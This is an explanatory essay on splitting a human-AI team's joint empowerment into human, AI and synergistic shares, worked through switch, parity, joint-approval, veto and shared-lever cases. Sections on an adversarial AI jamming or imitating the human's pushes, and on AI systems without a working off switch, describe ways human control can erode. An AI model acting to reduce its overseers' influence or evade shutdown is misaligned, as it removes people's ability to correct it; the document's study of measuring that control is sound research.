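# Splitting joint human-AI empowerment into individual and synergistic shares

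## Joint empowerment and the problem of dividing it

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent can influence what happens next. It applies to anything that acts on its surroundings, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. When a person and an AI system act on the same situation, they also have a joint empowerment, which can exceed what either could bring about alone. Dividing it means working out how much the human controls, how much the AI controls, and how much exists only because both act.

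Dividing joint empowerment matters for research on AI risk. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) warn in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that human control can erode through many transfers that each look unremarkable, and that avoiding this requires tracking the power people still hold. A team total doesn't measure that power, because it goes up even when an AI system gains a thousand new options and the person beside it gains none.

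### A switch and a lamp

Take a switch that controls a lamp. Someone in another room does not know whether the lamp is on, and information theory measures that uncertainty by *entropy*. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded the field, gave the formula. For a variable X whose values x occur with probabilities p(x),

Ent(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Textbooks write entropy as H, but here H stands for the human's action. A lamp that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. A lamp that is on nine evenings out of ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of "on" is usually right, and a lamp that is always on has 0 bits. For n equally likely values, the formula reduces to log₂ n, so doubling n adds one bit.

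Shannon listed three properties that a measure of uncertainty ought to have: it should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely possibilities, and give the same total when one choice is broken into two successive choices. He then proved that only this formula has all three, apart from the choice of unit. He wrote that the theorem lent the definition some plausibility, but that the definition's real justification lay in its implications.

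Now suppose the person in the other room learns the position of the switch. The *mutual information* between the switch X and the lamp Y is the amount by which this reduces the uncertainty about the lamp:

I(X;Y) = Ent(Y) − Ent(Y|X),

where Ent(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. With sound wiring nothing remains, and a switch that is up half the time carries 1 bit about the lamp. Cut the wire and the mutual information is zero.

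Faulty wiring lies in between. If the lamp shows the wrong state one time in a hundred, the switch is credited with 0.919 bits per setting. Shannon worked through the same case for a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second. He subtracted the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent, which is 81 bits a second, leaving 919. Subtracting the one per cent error rate would leave 990, but this method overstates what gets through. Shannon pointed out that a line whose output is pure chance still gets about half the symbols right, even though it transmits nothing.

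Two separate things go into a figure like this. One is the wiring, which fixes the probability p(y|x) of each lamp state for each switch position. Information theorists call such a rule a *channel*. The other is the habit of whoever works the switch, the *input distribution* p(x). A person who leaves the switch up 90 per cent of the time sends only 0.47 bits through perfect wiring. The *capacity* of a channel takes habit out of the account by assuming the best one:

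C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

The perfect lamp has a capacity of 1 bit and the faulty one 0.919 bits. In communications engineering, capacity is the maximum rate of reliable transmission (El Gamal and Kim, 2010, *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory*). Shannon proved that suitable coding can make errors as rare as desired at that rate, and that no coding can do so at a higher rate.

### Empowerment is potential influence

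In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, put an agent where Shannon had put a sender. The agent's actions are the input of the channel, and what its sensors register some steps later is the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

empowerment = max over p(actions) of I(actions; later sensor reading).

They wanted a drive for animals and robots that would not need a new reward function for every task. A companion paper of the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv), sums up the idea as "keep your options open" and works through small cases. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no empowerment, while an agent that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has one bit. On an endless grid, an agent that can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring cells can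 reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits over one step and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits over two. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the first years of work on the idea, gives the general rule that where chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

The word "distinguishable" matters in that rule because empowerment depends on what the agent's sensor registers. In another of the grid experiments, Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. Five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 bits close to the box, because the box's final position now counted among the outcomes. When they removed the box from the agent's sensor, the whole gain disappeared, although the agent could push the box exactly as before. An empowerment figure is therefore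 always relative to a stated outcome. A human and an AI may notice different things, and comparing their influence over two different sensors would mix unlike quantities. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv avoid this problem by assuming that both agents perceive the full state of the world after they act. Here, the human and the AI likewise share a single outcome variable, R.

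Empowerment describes what an agent could do. A person who never touches the switch has the same 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp as a person who flips it all evening. The definition maximises over distributions of actions, but the agent doesn't have to act according to the maximising distribution. In *AvE* (2020), which develops an empowerment method for AI assistants, this "probing" distribution is used only to compute the capacity, never to generate behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise use it to score a situation, not to model what the human will do.

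Influence is also different from correlation. Mutual information is symmetric, so we cannot tell from a log in which a switch and a lamp always agree which drives the other, or whether a timer drives both. Klyubin and colleagues stress that capacity presupposes complete control over the input. Salge and colleagues conclude that the probabilities p(y|x) have to come from intervening, which means setting the action and observing what follows. If an AI system predicts its user well, the logs will contain many matching actions and outcomes, and some of those matches will not reflect any influence by the user.

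Empowerment also does not depend on goals. If the lamp is wired backwards, so that "up" turns it off, the capacity is still 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose an interface that gives the person broad influence over things irrelevant to their goals, rather than one that would let them attain every goal they might hold. If a division of joint empowerment gives the human 80 per cent, the human has 80 per cent of the influence but may benefit very little from it.

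### From one agent to a team

Let H be the human's action, A the AI's action and R the outcome. The channel is now the rule p(r|h,a), which gives the probability of each outcome for each pair of actions. The *joint capacity* is the empowerment of the two treated as one actor:

C_joint = max over p(h,a) of I(H,A;R).

Here I(H,A;R) is the information that the pair of actions carries about the outcome, and the maximum is taken over all joint distributions of the actions, including correlated ones. Capdepuy and colleagues use this model both for two agents in one environment and for a single agent with two actuators. Engineers call the channel a multiple-access channel, the standard model of several senders who share one receiver. They usually assume that the senders choose their inputs independently. The maximum under that assumption, the *independent-action capacity*, cannot exceed the joint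 capacity, because the joint maximum also covers independent choices.

Joint capacity is already used without being divided. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) added it as an extra reward when they trained groups of cooperating agents. They describe it as the collective empowerment of the agents "if seen as a single organism", and note that it is an upper bound on each agent's own empowerment. The bound makes sense because someone who knows both actions knows at least as much about the outcome as someone who knows only one. But an upper bound is of little use to someone who suspects that the human's influence is close to zero.

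### What a division should satisfy

A division takes the channel p(r|h,a) and returns a number of bits for the human, one for the AI and, in most proposals, one for what they can achieve only by acting together. Four requirements for a division seem reasonable.

1. The parts sum to the team's capacity.
2. No part is negative.
3. A party without influence gets nothing. If p(r|h,a) is the same for every h, whatever a may be, the human's part is zero.
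4. The result does not hinge on an arbitrary choice by the analyst.

The parts must add up to the joint empowerment for the human's part to be a share of it. Negative parts are hard to interpret, because it is hard to see what less than no influence on an outcome would mean. A negative part often means that the method has counted the same bits for both parties and then subtracted some to make the total correct.

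The requirement about parties without influence is needed to rule out splitting every total equally. Such a split gives shares that add up to the total, are never negative and involve no choice that favours either side, but it also gives half the team's bits to a human whose switch is disconnected. The same issue arises in cooperative game theory, which studies how players who work together might share their gains. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (Madiman, 2008) lists three axioms for the best-known sharing rule, the Shapley value: the shares add up to the total, renaming the players changes nothing, and when two games are added together the shares add too. An equal split satisfies all three, so textbook statements include another axiom, that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing.

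Arbitrary choices make joint empowerment hard to divide. Some choices only define the question, such as what the influence is on and how many steps ahead to look, and a different R rightly gives a different answer. Other choices enter during the measurement. Measuring what the human controls alone requires an assumption about the AI, such as that it does nothing, acts at random, or does whatever helps the human most. If changing this assumption moves the human's share from a tenth to a half, and nothing in the situation favours any of the options, the share reflects the assumption as much as the team.

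Only one formula satisfies Shannon's requirements for entropy, but the four requirements above may conflict with one another. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that this happens in the related problem of dividing mutual information, where some of the properties researchers have asked for are incompatible and no single measure is preferable in every case.

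### Five test cases

Five small examples are enough to compare the proposals on equal terms. Each isolates a different way for two actions to combine. In the first three, H and A are each 0 or 1.

| Case | Outcome | Team capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate switches | R = (H, A) | 2 |
| Parity | R = H XOR A | 1 |
| Joint approval | R = H AND A | 1 |
| Menu with a veto | R = the AI's choice among n options if the human accepts, "nothing" if the human blocks | log₂(n+1) |
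| Shared lever | R = H + A + noise | 0.5 log₂(1 + P_H + P_A), for independent actions |

With *separate switches*, the human and the AI each control their own lamp. The outcome is the state of both lamps, which has four possible values, so joint empowerment is 2 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues use this channel as their prototype of agents that do not interfere with each other.

In *parity*, R is 1 when exactly one of the two actions is 1. It works like a staircase light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom, where flipping either switch always changes the light. R has two possible values, so the capacity is 1 bit.

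In *joint approval*, a payment goes through only with two signatures. This AND rule is called the binary multiplier channel because AND is the same as multiplying zeros and ones. *Generalized Multiple Access Channels with Confidential Messages* gives the channel's truth table and shows that two senders can get at most 1 bit through it between them. Three of the four action pairs block the payment, so if each party decides whether to sign by tossing its own fair coin, the payment goes through a quarter of the time and the outcome carries 0.81 bits. The outcome carries the full bit only if both signatures are present half the time.

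Parity and joint approval have equal capacities, with or without noise. If noise flips the outcome with probability q, *Deterministic Identification Over Multiple-Access Channels* (2023) gives both the same total, 1 bit minus the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. At q = 0.01 the total is 0.919 bits, the same as for the faulty lamp. But under joint approval either party can stop the payment alone, while under parity neither can determine the outcome without knowing what the other did. A division of the total should show this difference, which the total itself does not.

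The *menu with a veto* is closest to how people use AI assistants. The system proposes one of n actions, and a person clicks "accept" or "block". If the person blocks, nothing happens, which is a separate outcome, so there are n + 1 outcomes in total. A menu of 3 options gives the team 2 bits and a menu of 1,023 gives it 10, though the human has only two buttons in either case. To reach capacity, all the outcomes must be equally likely, so the human blocks one proposal in four on the short menu and one in 1,024 on the long one.

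The *shared lever* is the only case with continuous actions. Both parties push on one lever, and its final position is the sum of the two pushes plus random noise. The average square of a party's push is called its *power*, which is limited to P_H for the human and P_A for the AI. *The entropic doubling constant and robustness of Gaussian codebooks for additive-noise channels* (2024) describes this channel for noise of any shape; the test case uses bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with variance 1. Noise and power limits are both needed to keep the capacity finite. Without noise, the lever's position could encode endlessly many digits, and without power limits, a push could drown out any noise. Computing empowerment for simulated bodies raises the same problem, which *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also handles with a noisy sensor and a power limit.

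The formula takes three steps. When the pushes are independent their variances add, so the variance of R is at most 1 + P_H + P_A. Among all variables with a given variance v, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, 0.5 log₂(2πe·v), and R reaches it if both parties draw their pushes from Gaussian distributions at full power. What remains uncertain about R once both pushes are known is the noise alone, with entropy 0.5 log₂(2πe). Subtracting one from the other leaves

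I(H,A;R) = 0.5 log₂(1 + P_H + P_A).

For example, with P_H = 3 and P_A = 12, the team has 0.5 log₂ 16 = 2 bits. It can have more if the two parties' pushes are positively correlated. An upper bound in *Linear Sum Capacity for Gaussian Multiple Access Channels with Feedback* (2010) adds 2ρ√(P_H·P_A) inside the logarithm, where ρ is the correlation between the pushes. When ρ = 0, the bound equals the formula above.

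### Where the candidate divisions come from

Three bodies of research offer tools for dividing joint empowerment. Work on multi-agent empowerment defines joint capacity and provides ways to measure each party's influence separately. Studies of people and machines in this field have mostly combined the separate measures. *AvE* describes earlier research on games in which an artificial agent supports a human player. The designers combined the player's empowerment, the agent's own empowerment and the agent's empowerment over the player. Nobody in that line of research started with the joint measure and divided it.

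Partial information decomposition comes closest to a method for dividing joint empowerment. It splits the information that several sources carry about a target into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Riedl and Rosas apply it to a human, an AI and the outcome of their work together. But they divide mutual information, which depends on how the human and AI happen to behave. Joint empowerment is a maximum over all the ways they might behave, so a method for dividing mutual information does not automatically apply to it.

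Cooperative game theory provides rules for dividing a total, such as Shapley shares. Madiman applies it to information theory by treating the senders on a multiple-access channel as players in a cooperative game. These senders are users of a communication network who have to agree on transmission rates.

A literature search up to early December 2026 found no published work that divides a human-AI team's joint capacity into the human's part, the AI's part and the part that needs both. The five cases therefore require new calculations, and each tool needs some adapting first.

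## What one party controls alone depends on what the other does

To measure what the human controls alone, we have to turn the team's channel p(r|h,a) into a rule p(r|h) that takes only the human's action as input. Each assumption about what the AI does gives a different rule. In the parity case, the human's share can be the team's whole capacity or zero, depending on the assumption.

### Assumptions about the AI

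The simplest assumption holds the AI at a *baseline action* a₀, such as doing nothing:

C_H(a₀) = max over p(h) of I(H;R | A = a₀).

*AvE* in effect works this way, since its formula for the human's empowerment has no term for what the assistant does while the human moves. But an idle machine can still affect the human's empowerment. In *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) simulated a person whose way is barred by a laser, and a robot that can block the beam with its body. The person's empowerment rises when the robot stands in the beam, falls when it stands right beside the person and gets in the way, and doesn't change when it stands far off.

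If the AI follows a known policy π(a), we can average its actions into the channel:

p_π(r|h) = Σ_a π(a) p(r|h,a).

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define human empowerment this way, and one of their examples shows how much it depends on the robot's policy. A human has three steps, four possible goals and a board of seven toggles. The robot either keeps the toggles working and blocks the goals, or disables the toggles and keeps the goals reachable. With the toggles working, the human has eight options at each step (flip one of the seven, or none), which makes 9 bits over three steps. With the goals reachable, there are only 13 distinguishable histories (one of four goals reached at one of three steps, or no goal at all), or 3.70 bits. The human's available actions and the rules of the environment are the same in both cases.

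*Effective empowerment*, from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), is the mutual information between the human's actions and later states when both the human and the AI follow their current policies. This lets researchers estimate it from recorded behaviour, but a person who always presses the same button scores zero, however many buttons there are.

When the AI's policy is unknown, a common substitute is *random interference*, which treats the AI's actions as noise. Salge and Polani tested how much such a substitute affects the result, but with the roles reversed. They computed the empowerment of a robot that shuts down when a person comes too close, changing only the model of where the person might walk in the next three steps. Under the more accurate of the two models, in which the person heads for the upper left, the zone of zero empowerment moved and the contrast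 between good and bad positions sharpened.

The AI's action may also be random but *observed*. The human's influence is then I(H;R|A), the information H carries about the outcome for someone who already knows A. Capdepuy and colleagues use this quantity as the limit on each agent's individual rate. They point out that an agent cannot know what another agent is doing at the same moment unless both draw on earlier shared information. The measure therefore suits an auditor with a full log better than it suits the human at the moment of acting.

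The most pessimistic assumption is an AI that works against the human:

C_worst = min over π(a) of max over p(h) of I(H;R).

Engineers study this situation as an *arbitrarily varying channel*, which *Entanglement Enabled Data Transmission over an Arbitrarily Varying Channel* (2026) defines as a family of channels whose state a jammer controls. It doesn't matter whether the AI chooses its policy before or after the human chooses a distribution, because mutual information is convex in the channel and the minimum and maximum can therefore be taken in either order. *Reliable Communication under the Influence of a State-Constrained Jammer* (2017) uses this convexity in its proofs.

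*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes a dungeon-game opponent with a similar aim. The opponent is programmed to raise its own empowerment and lower the player's, with equal weight on each, so it steers the game towards positions where the player has few options. The worst-case formula is harsher because the AI also interferes while the human is acting.

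### The five cases under each assumption

In parity, an AI that chooses 1 with probability q turns the human's channel into the faulty lamp with error rate q. The human's empowerment is then 1 − Ent(q) bits, where Ent(q) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. This is 1 bit if the AI's action is fixed and 0 bits if the AI tosses a fair coin, because the light is then equally likely to be on or off whatever the human does.

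In joint approval, an AI that always approves leaves the human with 1 bit and an AI that always refuses leaves 0. Suppose instead that it approves at random half the time. If the human approves with probability p, the payment goes through with probability p/2. A human refusal settles the outcome, while a human approval leaves one bit of uncertainty, namely the AI's coin. So

I(H;R) = Ent(p/2) − p.

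The maximum is at p = 2/5, where the formula gives 0.722 − 0.4 ≈ 0.322 bits (exactly log₂(5/4)). An observer who knows the AI's choices assigns the human 1 bit when the AI approves and 0 when it refuses, an average of 0.5 bits.

The table gives the human's capacity in bits for all five cases. The lever has P_H = 3 and P_A = 12 as before, and "random" there means a Gaussian push at full power.

| Assumption about the AI | Separate switches | Parity | Joint approval | Menu with a veto | Shared lever |
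|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action | 1 | 1 | 1 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random, unobserved | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Random, observed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |

Separate switches and the menu give 1 bit throughout, because the outcome always shows what the human did. With the menu, the outcome is "nothing" exactly when the human has blocked a proposal. Two agents can also get in each other's way without losing any capacity. In an example from Capdepuy and colleagues, two agents on neighbouring tiles in a row must each step left or right. If they step towards each other, they collide and stay put. But none of the outcomes possible after an agent steps left are possible after it steps right, so it keeps its full bit whatever the other does.

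The 0.15 bits for the lever come from adding the AI's push to the noise:

0.5 log₂(1 + P_H/(1 + P_A)) = 0.5 log₂(16/13) ≈ 0.15.

The worst case is also 0.15 bits, because Gaussian noise is the most damaging noise of a given power. But if the AI is stronger than the human, reliable communication at this rate is possible only if the human and the person reading the lever share a random key that the AI doesn't have. Without one, the AI can imitate the human's pushes so that the reader can't tell the two apart, and the capacity for reliable communication is zero.

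The human's control can also depend on who observes the AI's action. Under parity, if the human sees that action before acting, the human fully controls the light and no log is needed. In joint approval, the human still has 0.32 bits after seeing the AI's signature first, because the human can't make a payment go through once the AI has refused it.

All these figures assume that the AI acts without seeing what the human does. Salge and Polani also simulated a robot that copies the person's movements whenever it has a line of sight, and observed that such reliable reactions extend the person's influence. On the lever, an AI that pushes in the same direction as the human and twice as hard makes the outcome 3H plus noise, which gives the human 0.5 log₂ 28 ≈ 2.40 bits. This is the most the team can have when it coordinates its pushes. An AI that pushes back with equal force cancels the human's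 push and leaves the human with 0 bits.

### Two pendulums and a tendon

A fixed coin toss is a crude model of a partner with its own aims. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin model each agent as facing interference from others that are also maximising their influence. The calculation has four steps.

1. *Linearise the dynamics.* Take the path the system would follow if nobody acted, and work out how small pushes by each agent shift every agent's later state. The result is a matrix of gains, with each agent's effect on itself along the diagonal and its effects on the others elsewhere.
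2. *Count the other agent's pushes as noise.* With one push each, a gain g₁₁ from agent 1 to itself, a gain g₁₂ from agent 2 to agent 1, and sensor noise of variance 1, agent 1 has 0.5 log₂(1 + g₁₁²P₁/(1 + g₁₂²P₂)) bits.
3. *Distribute each agent's power.* Over a longer horizon an agent has many pushes to divide its power among. The best division favours those with a high gain relative to the noise. Engineers call the method water-filling, because the power spreads like water over an uneven floor and collects where the floor is lowest.
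4. *Repeat until nothing changes.* Agent 1's division alters the noise that agent 2 faces, and the reverse. The algorithm updates each agent in turn while holding the other fixed. Where it settles is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can raise its own empowerment by changing its division alone.

To choose a real movement, each agent picks the action that leads to the highest empowerment at the next moment, assuming the other agent does nothing. The model thus includes the other agent's interference when measuring empowerment but ignores it when choosing an action.

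Shah and colleagues tested it on two simulated pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent applies torque only at its own hinge and senses only its own angle. They looked 1.3 seconds ahead in 0.01-second steps, varied each agent's maximum torque, and counted a pendulum as upright when it was within 1 radian of vertical.

When one agent was much stronger, it tended to reach the upright position and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. Neither agent got upright with a maximum torque below about 0.5. When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand pendulum got upright over a much larger range of torques, including some where it couldn't have managed alone. A stronger helper widened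 that range. Whether a stronger partner reduces an agent's influence therefore depends on the partner's aim.

An important difference between the pendulums and a human-AI team is that each pendulum agent has its own outcome, so both angles can be upright at once. For a lever, which has a single position, the formula in step 2 gives the human the same 0.15 bits as the table when both gains are set to 1. Salge and Polani describe control over a shared variable as a limited resource. In their shutdown simulation, the person gains influence over the robot's position in exactly the area where the robot's own empowerment starts to drop.

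### Why the separate figures do not sum to the total

Van der Heiden and colleagues introduced joint empowerment as a cheaper substitute for measuring every agent's influence on every other, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the group. For a team with one shared outcome, their upper bound on each agent's own empowerment takes a single line to prove. If the human and the AI choose independently, then

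I(H;R) ≤ I(H;R|A) ≤ I(H,A;R) ≤ C_joint.

The first step holds because A is independent of H, so knowing A cannot reduce the information R gives about H. The second follows from the *chain rule* of information theory, I(H,A;R) = I(A;R) + I(H;R|A), because I(A;R) cannot be negative. The last holds because C_joint also covers independent choices. The bound therefore applies to every row of the table.

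The amounts that the human and the AI each control need not add up to the team's total. On the lever, the human has 1 bit when the AI's action is known, and the AI has 0.5 log₂ 13 ≈ 1.85 bits when the human's action is known. These sum to 2.85 bits, but the team has only 2 bits when the two push independently. If each party instead counts as noise for the other, the human has 0.15 bits and the AI has 1, for a sum of 1.15. In parity with two fair coins, the sum is 2 bits when the other party's action is known and 0 when it counts as noise, while the team's total is 1 bit.

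This pattern is general. As long as both parties' figures come from the same pair of independent distributions, the unobserved figures never sum to more than I(H,A;R) and the observed figures never sum to less. Mixing the two kinds does give the right total. By the chain rule, the human's unobserved 0.15 plus the AI's observed 1.85 makes 2 bits, and so does the human's observed 1 plus the AI's unobserved 1. But the human's share is 7.5 per cent in one version and 50 per cent in the other, and nothing about the lever favours either. (Shapley shares average over such orders.)

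### With and without an off switch

If people can switch an AI off, the baseline C_H(off) is what the human could still do after using the switch. If the human in parity had an extra button that locks the AI's switch in place, they could press it and then control the light whatever policy the AI follows, so the worst case would rise from 0 bits to 1. On the lever, it would rise from 0.15 to 1. In general, adding a working off switch to the human's actions makes the worst case at least as high as the baseline, because the human can always switch the AI off first. The baseline is a sensible choice for such a system, since it measures influence that the human is guaranteed to have.

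The guarantee holds only if the switch works whatever the AI does, and it covers only what the remaining process allows. Under joint approval, switching off the AI removes a signature. The human then has 0 bits if the rules still require two signatures, or 1 bit if they fall back to requiring one. The baseline should therefore describe the situation after a shutdown, which may be worse than before anyone installed the AI.

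For an AI that people cannot switch off, the same baseline describes a situation they cannot bring about, so it can greatly overstate their influence. Averaging over the AI's actual policy measures their present influence better, but the result holds only as long as the policy does. In the parity example, an update that replaces the AI's constant action with a coin toss reduces the human's influence from 1 bit to 0, even though the channel p(r|h,a) stays the same. The worst-case measure is unaffected by such policy changes, but it is crude. It gives the human 0 bits under joint approval even if the AI has signed every payment for ten years.

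A compromise is to take the worst case over only the policies there is reason to expect. Salge and Polani describe something like this in a dungeon game where the player could kill a computer-controlled companion with an arrow. The companion's model initially made all the player's actions equally likely, so the companion avoided the player's line of fire. Once the designers added a "trust" assumption that ruled out lethal actions, the companion was less inclined to flee. Under joint approval, if the AI's probability of refusing a payment is always at most 10 per cent, the human has at least 0.76 bits of empowerment. Someone has to establish that limit, though, and past approvals are weak evidence about an AI that may have changed since.

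## What coordination adds

A human and an AI that act independently cannot match their actions to each other. If they can, for example by agreeing on a plan beforehand, the team may control more of the outcome. The *coordination gain* measures how much more:

coordination gain = joint capacity − independent-action capacity.

This is the simplest exact way to define "only joint action achieves it". Capdepuy and colleagues studied it in 2012 for two agents in a shared environment.

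Of the five test cases, only the shared lever has a coordination gain. Fully coordinated pushes raise the team's total by 0.40 bits, from 2 to 2.40. In the other four cases, independent choices already reach the joint capacity. Joint approval, for instance, gives its full bit if each party signs with probability 0.707, because both signatures are then present half the time.

### The binary adder

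The main example in Capdepuy and colleagues' paper resembles a noiseless lever that each party can push in one of two ways. Each party chooses 0 or 1, and the outcome is the sum, R = H + A. Engineers call this channel the binary adder or the binary erasure channel.

Without noise, the information the outcome carries about the actions equals the outcome's entropy. If each party independently chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the sum is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. This gives 1.5 bits, the most that independent choices can achieve. By coordinating, the team can make the three sums equally likely and reach log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, a coordination gain of about 0.085 bits. It does this by choosing (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/3 each and (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 1/6 each. The actions then match two-thirds of the time, and their correlation,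 measured as I(H;A), is 1 − Ent(1/3) ≈ 0.082 bits.

Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the correlation to set an upper limit on the gain, as it does in most of the channels they examined. They suggested that the adder might use the shared information twice. A more direct explanation is that correlation reduces the doubt left by the outcome more than it reduces the entropy of the action pair. The information in the outcome equals the entropy of the pair minus the doubt about the pair that remains once the outcome is known. Correlation reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.918. Only a sum of 1 leaves any doubt, which is one bit about which party chose 1, and with correlated actions this sum comes up a third of the time instead of half. The remaining doubt therefore falls from 0.5 bits to 0.333, and this drop of 0.167 bits is larger than the 0.082 bits of entropy lost.

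Weaker correlation gives a larger gain per bit of correlation. If the actions match 51 per cent of the time, the correlation is only 0.0003 bits but the gain is 0.0097 bits, more than thirty times as much. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2016) proved a related result in *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC*, for a relay that receives information about both senders' messages and returns a few bits to each before they transmit. As the number of returned bits shrinks towards zero, the gain per bit grows without limit on both the binary adder and the Gaussian lever.

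### Where the extra bits come from

To coordinate, the parties need a shared signal C, such as a plan or a common history. Suppose it affects the outcome only through the two actions. Capdepuy and colleagues proved that the gain disappears once the information in the signal is discounted. What the actions reveal beyond the signal is

I(H,A;R|C) = Σ_c p(c) I(H,A;R | C = c).

Given C, the two parties choose independently, because C was the only source of correlation. Each term in the sum is therefore at most the independent-action capacity, and so is their average.

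On the adder, a suitable plan has both parties choose 0 one time in six, has both choose 1 one time in six, and otherwise has each toss a coin. This produces the best mix of action pairs. The coins supply 1.5 bits two thirds of the time, or 1 bit on average, and the plan supplies the other 0.585. So the team's total rises from 1.5 bits to 1.585, while the part that comes from the parties' own choices falls from 1.5 bits to 1.

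In a human-AI team, the 0.585 bits of influence belong to whoever writes the plan. If the AI sends instructions and the human follows them, the influence is the AI's, even though some of it passes through the human's actions. The channel p(r|h,a) is the same whoever writes the plan, so a formula that uses only the channel can't determine whose influence it is.

The relay that Noorzad and colleagues studied avoids this limit because the bits it returns depend on the senders' messages, so the correlation it creates carries information that the senders chose. A plan made before anyone knows what the parties want to do cannot have this effect.

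### Whether the gain has a limit

To find out how large the gain can be, Capdepuy and colleagues sampled channels with two actions per party, four outcomes, and only probabilities that are multiples of a quarter. Each of the four action pairs has 35 possible outcome distributions, so there are 35⁴ = 1,500,625 such channels. In every channel they sampled, the joint capacity was at most twice the independent-action capacity, and searches with other numbers of actions and outcomes found no exception.

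They observed this limit but did not prove it. An earlier doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010), had already stated it as a conjecture. The thesis also describes the *totalistic* channel, which reaches the limit exactly. If the two actions match, the outcome equals them, and if they differ, the outcome is a coin toss. Independent parties get at most 0.5 bits through this channel, and parties who always match get 1 bit.

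The conjecture is true whenever one party has only two actions. Suppose the human does.

1. Take the correlated distribution p(h,a) that achieves the joint capacity. For each AI action a, let M(a) be the larger of the two probabilities p(a|h), one for each human action.
2. Add up M(a) over all the AI's actions and call the sum S. It is at most 2, because each M(a) is at most p(a|0) + p(a|1), and these add up to 2 over all a.
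3. Now let the parties choose independently, the human with probabilities p(h) and the AI with probabilities M(a)/S. Each pair of actions then has at least half the probability it had under p(h,a).
4. The independent distribution is therefore a mixture in which p(h,a) has a weight of at least one half. Mutual information is concave in the input distribution, meaning that a mixture carries at least the weighted average of what its components carry. So the independent choices achieve at least half the joint capacity.

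This proof covers every channel with two actions per party. It also covers a human who can only accept or block, however many actions the AI has. If both parties have more than two actions, the same argument shows only that the joint capacity is at most k times the independent-action capacity, where k is the smaller of the two action counts.

However, the conjecture does not hold in general. *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample called the signalling game. Each party picks a number from 1 to n and guesses the other's number. If both guesses are right, the outcome is the pair of numbers they picked. Otherwise, it is a random pair. Coordinated parties always guess correctly, so they have 2 log₂ n bits of joint empowerment, which grows without limit as n increases.

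The independent-action capacity stays at about 1.5 bits for large n, although Seshadri and colleagues write that it tends to zero as n grows. Each party can toss a coin between "pick 1, guess 1" and "pick 2, guess 2", which makes both guesses right half the time. With large n, the outcome shows almost perfectly whether they were right (1 bit) and, when they were, which number it was (another bit, half the time). The total of about 1.5 bits is close to the most that independent choices can achieve for any n. The gap between coordinated and independent action still grows without limit. With a thousand numbers to choose from, coordination gives 19.9 bits, compared with about 1.5 for independent action.

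The coordination gain can also be hard to compute. Standard methods find the joint capacity efficiently, but a mixture of two independent distributions is usually not independent, so the search for the best independent distribution can stop at a local optimum. Seshadri and colleagues cite a proof that computing the independent-action capacity to high precision is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They also give an efficient algorithm for a large family of channels in which one party has two actions.

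### Three classes of channel

Capdepuy and colleagues sort channels into three classes by how the parties' actions interfere.

In a *non-interfering* channel, such as separate switches, both parties can have their maximum influence at once. Correlating their actions only reduces the variety of outcomes.

A *weakly interfering* channel has no coordination gain either, but one party's influence reduces the other's. In parity, the standard example, a shared signal lets the parties take turns keeping still, which gives each 0.5 bits on average without either observing the other's action. Independent choices can't give both that much. Joint approval and the menu with a veto also belong in this class, because the parties' maximum rates add up to more than the team's total.

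A *strongly interfering* channel has a positive coordination gain. The binary adder, the totalistic channel and the shared lever are examples.

A small change to the available actions can move a team from one class to another. Capdepuy and colleagues showed this with the two agents in a row of tiles, who each keep a full bit even when they collide. They varied the distance between the agents, then added a third action, "stay". The figures are the team's capacities in bits.

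| Empty tiles between the agents | Left or right only | With "stay", independent | With "stay", coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.92 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

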